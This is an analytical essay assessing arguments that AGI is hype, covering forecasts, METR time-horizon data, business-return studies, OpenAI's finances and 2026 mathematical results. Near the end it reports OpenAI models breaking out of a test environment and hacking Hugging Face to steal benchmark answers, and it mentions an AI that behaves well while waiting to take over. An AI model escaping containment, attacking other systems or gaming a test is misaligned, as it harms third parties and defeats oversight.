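Even if Heaven is right about all three marks, AGI could still be coming, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons and talk about it like a cult. But the comparison does affect how much to trust believers' testimony. If engineers in San Francisco believe in AGI largely because their friends do, their views are not independent, and Klein's "person after person" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

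Heaven also objects to AGI directly. Technical doubts aside, he says, the case for it assumes that intelligence is "a commodity you can get more of" by adding data or computing power, and he denies that it is. He may well be right that intelligence isn't one substance, but the forecasts need only assume that more computing and better training will keep improving performance on a wide range of tasks. Researchers can measure such improvement, as DeepSeek did when R1-Zero's score on a mathematics contest rose fivefold during training.

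In 2025 he could have used better evidence, the opinion of researchers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cited a survey of nearly 500 of them in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But researchers have not been good at predicting the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median guess was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced a proof of one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. That doesn't refute the 76%, since developers did more than scale up their early-2025 approaches, but it makes the first survey a weak basis for confidence that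 AGI is far off.

### Is the belief unfalsifiable?

Heaven is right about people who say only that AGI will arrive eventually, since no date can refute that claim. But some forecasters are more specific. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) laid out a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, with numbers that readers could check along the way.

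Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that, by the end of 2025, the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's climax would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In November 2025 the scenario's writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. To a sceptic this will look like the flexible scheme at work. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its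 human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and explained that they had been looking to replace a method with "huge weaknesses".

A forecaster who keeps revising can still avoid being wrong, so old forecasts need scoring. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six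 and 18.

This record contradicts the idea that AGI is a prophecy that keeps failing. It is weaker evidence that AGI is close, because many of the questions were about benchmarks. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had expected.

The charge of unfalsifiability has more force against predictions of extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a month after Heaven's essay. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work, so they are not AGI sceptics. They complain that critics who say their work will destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer. An AI that could take over but was waiting for a better moment might behave well until then, so good behaviour today would be weak evidence against the theory. Whether that makes the theory bad or only makes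 the danger hard to test is a separate question from whether AGI is possible.

### Does AGI mean anything?

Hanna and Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" and give examples. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI instead defined it by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no pithy definition.

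Researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. *Levels of AGI*, which Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A "Competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and higher grades require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles. The paper rated the chatbots of the time "Emerging", the lowest grade of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, which appeared two weeks before Heaven's essay, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as the standard and tested ten areas of ability drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

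The value of such a score depends on how its areas are weighted. An AI could reach 90% while lacking one ability that most jobs need, and people who reject the list of areas will not accept the total. Scores can also depend on the testing software. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers had already cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

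Disagreement over definitions therefore weakens some claims much more than others. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test, so Heaven's complaint is fair in their case. It doesn't apply to forecasts of a clearly defined milestone, such as the Automated Coder. Hassabis has at least proposed a test that could prove him wrong. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he wants an "Einstein Test", which would check whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity.

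### Who gains from the belief

Heaven observes that AGI now supports the profits of some of the world's most valuable companies. The AI Now Institute had made this argument earlier in 2025, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI always seems close, investors keep paying for computing power, and any present downside looks small beside the promised benefit. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (autumn 2026), called the threat of extinction a story imposed by the industry.

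This account of where the warnings came from does not fit the history. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel, who still thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about the danger, recalls him visiting Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. There was no AGI industry then for anyone to promote. Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks, according to his biography at Common Dreams. Non-profits have interests too, since they need donors and attention, and Hanna and Bender have a book to sell called *The AI Con*. But the wish to sell AI cannot explain warnings from people who gain nothing from the sales and want them to stop.

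The AI Now Institute has a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The institute argues that people who warn about AGI help the industry by making its products sound powerful and encouraging a race with China. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky supports this. The argument gives people a reason to be careful about how they warn, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

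Heaven alleges that belief in AGI diverts money and talent, distorts policy, and encourages complacency about present problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is an example of that complacency. The AI Now Institute reports that he dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. On policy, Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped to motivate the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

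Belief in AGI has since also pushed policy towards restricting AI. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The six researchers still agree with Heaven. They call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless building of data centres a bigger threat.

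Heaven's argument that money spent on AGI is a harmful diversion depends on whether AGI is coming, which his comparison to a conspiracy theory cannot settle. If AGI were three years away, preparing for it would be among the most sensible things a government could do.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

A year after the essay, several forecasters had moved their dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

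They admitted that the model had been wrong and tried several other methods. Extending recent trends in a straight line or an exponential curve gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That figure is the least reliable because it comes from unlikely runs of a model that had just failed. The whole update depends heavily on one company's progress, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

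Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the update went in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suspected that many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

Legg's prediction has hardly changed, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that AGI's date always recedes. He gave a date of around 2028 on his blog in 2011 and repeated it in 2023. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that he had become slightly more confident. By "Minimal AGI" he means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

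The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May and got very different answers, which it published that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
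| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, as of 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the June panel | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Experts on the June panel | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

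Some of the gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones. An AI could do what a typical person can do and still lack the judgement of a good surgeon or barrister. The panel also answered months before METR's estimate. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would come very close to meeting the panel's standard, and Lifland and colleagues think there is a fair chance of that within 14 months. Their forecast and the panel's are about two decades apart for much the same event.

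Superforecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, which is evidence against the later dates, though they may not be making the same mistake about whole occupations. The nearer forecasts will be tested first. Mowshowitz has said he would be surprised but not shocked if 2028 ended without something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, assuming nobody slows development down.

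## The December "Hype Correction" package and the year after it

The magazine published its "Hype Correction" package on 15 December 2025, six weeks after Heaven's essay on AGI. In *Hype Correction*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the magazine says it coined the phrase. The package became a finalist, as did "Power Hungry".

Several contributors each examined one promise. O'Donnell reviewed Altman's public statements and showed how often they had shaped other people's discussion of AI. David Rotman reported that startups using AI to look for new materials had yet to produce a commercial success. Margaret Mitchell argued that chatbots were drawing attention away from more useful kinds of AI, which classify and predict instead of generating text and pictures.

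Michelle Kim concluded that a chatbot that could pass the bar exam couldn't yet replace lawyers, and perhaps never would. Two months later, on a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discussed a related argument that the way the legal profession works will stop even very capable AI from cutting costs soon. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents more cheaply, they may file more of them.

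### GPT-5 and Heaven's four points

In the opening essay, "The great AI hype correction of 2025", Heaven complained that the heads of AI companies had promised to replace office workers, bring abundance and help cure diseases, and had not delivered. Surveys suggested business use was stalling, and new models no longer felt like leaps.

His main example was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Altman had advertised it as a "PhD-level expert in anything" and posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. Many users found it little better than the models they already had. Garrison Lovely recalled in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, another article in the package, that the launch also had bugs and that OpenAI shut off its older models without warning, then quickly backed down. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, announced that "the era of boundary-breaking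 advancements is over".

METR's measurements gave a different picture. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon of the best models had therefore more than doubled in five months, somewhat faster than the seven-month doubling time of the previous six years. GPT-5 looked disappointing next to Altman's advertising and OpenAI's own o3, which had come out four months earlier.

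Heaven partly made this point himself. He warned that the swing from hype to anti-hype could go too far, and that it would be rash to dismiss AI because companies had oversold it. OpenAI had released its reasoning models o1 and o3 not long before GPT-5, which "doesn't sound like hitting a wall to me". (He also listed the video model Sora 2, which in fact came out the month after GPT-5.)

The essay's four points were these:

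1. LLMs are not everything. Heaven called it "obvious" that they are not the way to AGI, and cited Sutskever, who thinks they learn many specific tasks without learning the principles behind them. A student can memorise a thousand algebra problems without being able to solve any algebra problem.
2. AI is not a quick fix. Heaven borrowed an explanation from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy: chatbots beat the average person at many things but do not beat experts, so they help consumers without transforming businesses that employ experts.
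3. There may be a bubble, and the kind matters. The mortgage bubble of 2008 left behind debt and overpriced houses, while the dot-com bubble left the cables and companies of the modern internet.
4. ChatGPT was neither the beginning nor the end. It came out of a decade of work on deep learning, in a field that dates from the 1950s, and research was busier than ever.

The word "obvious" was too strong even in December 2025. Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he helped create the technology, but he also runs Safe Superintelligence, a company betting on new ideas.

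### The 95% figure and Upwork's agents

The best-known evidence for the disappointment was a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at MIT, which found that 95% of businesses had got no return from generative AI. Technology shares briefly fell. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, which is a small and informal basis for such a precise number.

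Heaven explained that the measure of success was narrow. It covered AI systems built for a particular company, and counted one as a failure if the company had not scaled it beyond a pilot within six months. Workers at around 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts, but the researchers did not measure the benefits.

The report's breakdown weakens the headline further. About 60% of organisations had considered such a system, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had, about one in four put the system into full use, which isn't a terrible rate for experimental software.

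Upwork, the freelance marketplace, published a more direct test in November. Its researchers gave agents built on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more than 300 real jobs, choosing simple, low-priced ones to give them a reasonable chance. The agents still failed at many of the jobs when working alone. When human experts reviewed the work and gave feedback, completion rates rose by up to 70% in relative terms, which would take an agent from finishing 30% of its jobs to about 51%. Upwork sells human expertise, so it had an interest in this result, but the result fits what Caiwei Chen found when she tried Manus in March.

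Heaven compared the study with Altman's January forecast that agents joining the workforce might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. At most companies, agents had not done so. The forecast was much more accurate for programming, although the change came about a year late.

### Were programmers faster with AI?

Edd Gent spoke to more than 30 developers, executives and researchers for his feature on coding. They disagreed about how much AI helped, and the best available evidence suggested that developers could misjudge their own experience.

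That evidence came from a METR trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and METR warned against applying the result to other programmers. These developers knew their code very well, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

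METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4% (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR thought the true saving was probably larger. It decided to redesign the experiment because too few people would still agree to work without the tools.

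In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Newport reports surveying more than 300 developers over the winter and finding that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. The 19% figure reflects early-2025 tools and is now dated. Gent's broader doubt has held up better, because writing code faster does not always save labour. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software with AI but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release.

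### The safety advocates

Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Officials in the Trump administration were using the reception of GPT-5 against them. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

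Most of Lovely's interviewees had moved their expected dates for dangerous AI slightly later during 2025. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The later dates had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on safety. She added that during the ChatGPT era, expectations for AGI had moved from many decades away to between a few years and 20 years away.

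Lovely chose people already known for their worries about AI, so the interviews show how a movement reacted to a setback but are little evidence of what AI researchers generally think. But the advocates interpreted GPT-5 more accurately than the officials did. One underwhelming product could not prove much about AGI, and in 2026 several forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier again.

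### Progress in 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so Karpathy's distinction between average people and experts no longer holds on those tasks. However, these time horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a much higher one.

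Some people had expected progress to slow at an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The economist Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, argued that the industry had reached "peak GenAI". Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next:

loss = −average of log(probability given to each actual next token)

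In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct tokens a higher probability. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction normally requires more computing power than the last. The data are strong evidence that AI progress did not peak in 2025, though they come from one company and one kind of text, and ability does not improve at a fixed rate as loss falls.

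The most striking results were in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out.

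No one could have solved problems like these by remembering worked solutions, because none existed. Sutskever may still be right that models generalise worse than people, in that they need far more examples to learn a skill. But that weakness has limited models much less than Heaven's essay implied. Heaven's fourth point and his warning about anti-hype now look better than his first. Whether LLMs can lead to AGI is unsettled, and it was never obvious that they couldn't.

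### Revenue, losses and jobs

*No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*, by Alex Heath, draws on conversations with the people doing the spending. Most thought that investors were overexcited and that someone else would suffer. Altman pointed to tiny startups with high valuations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said, without naming OpenAI, that some companies were "YOLOing" (taking reckless bets). Mark Zuckerberg thought that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that spending too little was the greater risk.

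According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), the big technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on chips and data centres. Heath cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to justify its investment. He also described circular deals, in which a supplier such as Nvidia invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the supplier's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is.

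Heaven quoted a more relaxed investor, Glenn Hutchins, who said that almost every data centre had a solvent customer contracted to take its output. That is reassuring when the customer is Microsoft, but OpenAI can honour its contracts only if it keeps raising money or becomes profitable. Heaven's comparison with the dot-com bubble also needs a qualification, since an AI crash might leave less useful infrastructure behind. AI chips go out of date in a few years, while buried cable lasts for decades.

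OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. At that rate, it would lose $140 billion in a little over three years. Heath had cited a projection that OpenAI would burn through that much cash by 2029. The company seems roughly on course to do so, although an operating loss is not the same as cash spending.

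OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, but Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the figure had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Heaven's remark that LLMs had "no real business model" now looks wrong, given how much customers pay for them. His question of whether companies will ever recover what they have spent is still open.

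Evidence on the wider economy mostly supports the package. In 2024, the year he won the Nobel prize in economics, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over a decade. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) said in May that the data was "still largely on his side". Call centres are an obvious place for chatbots to replace people. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a real decline but far from mass replacement. The Philippine industry was still adding workers in 2025.

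These figures fit badly with the explanation that Heaven took from Karpathy. If AI had failed to transform the economy only because it could not beat experts, it should have had much larger effects by late 2026 in the fields where it can. Companies also have to reorganise their work, check the output and decide who is liable for mistakes, which takes longer than releasing a model. Because of this delay, weak economic data in 2026 cannot show that the effects will stay small.

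### The magazine on the summer of 2026

Heaven's tone changed that summer, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's computers to steal the answers to a benchmark. In the magazine's newsletter, he wrote that OpenAI's account had given him "genuine chills" about what LLMs could now do. He still called the incident a case of "human hubris, not rogue AI", in which the people building the technology did not fully understand what they were doing.

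In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of LLMs, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Heaven responded on 14 September with "The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?" He found the agreement hard to believe because Musk and Altman had been attacking each other in court a few months earlier. According to the summary in the magazine's Japanese edition, he traced the hacking to a flaw in training, thought a slowdown would mainly give the labs time to sort out their disorder, and wanted them to be more transparent.

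Eight days later the magazine ran "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", an opinion piece by Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They argued that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they seemed. They objected especially to the phrase "rogue model", because it makes a product sound powerful while shifting responsibility away from the company that built it.

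They are right that OpenAI, which built the models and the test environment, should answer for both. But poor security explains only how the models could get out, not how they found a way into another company's systems and carried out the attack. The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what this implied.

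The reply is stronger for mathematics, because outsiders can check the results without trusting Anthropic's marketing. In July an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions built from polynomials. The conjecture says that if a certain determinant, calculated from the function's rates of change, is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial function can always reverse the original. A mathematician can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

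Checking a proof does not reveal how much help the model had or how much of the method was already familiar, and companies can understate both. In October Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained clearly that an internal Anthropic model had produced a proof refuting two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and that she and Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Gebru and Bender's advice to consult independent experts was good, and by the end of the year those experts were confirming much of what the companies had said about mathematics.

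*Deconstructing AI Hype*, by Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang (2026), also challenges the idea of a hype correction. It argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, whether or not it describes the technology accurately. It therefore rejects teaching people what AI can really do as a remedy, and recommends organised resistance. Accuracy still matters to that resistance, because a campaign against a useless product needs different arguments and laws from a campaign against one that can break into other companies' computers.
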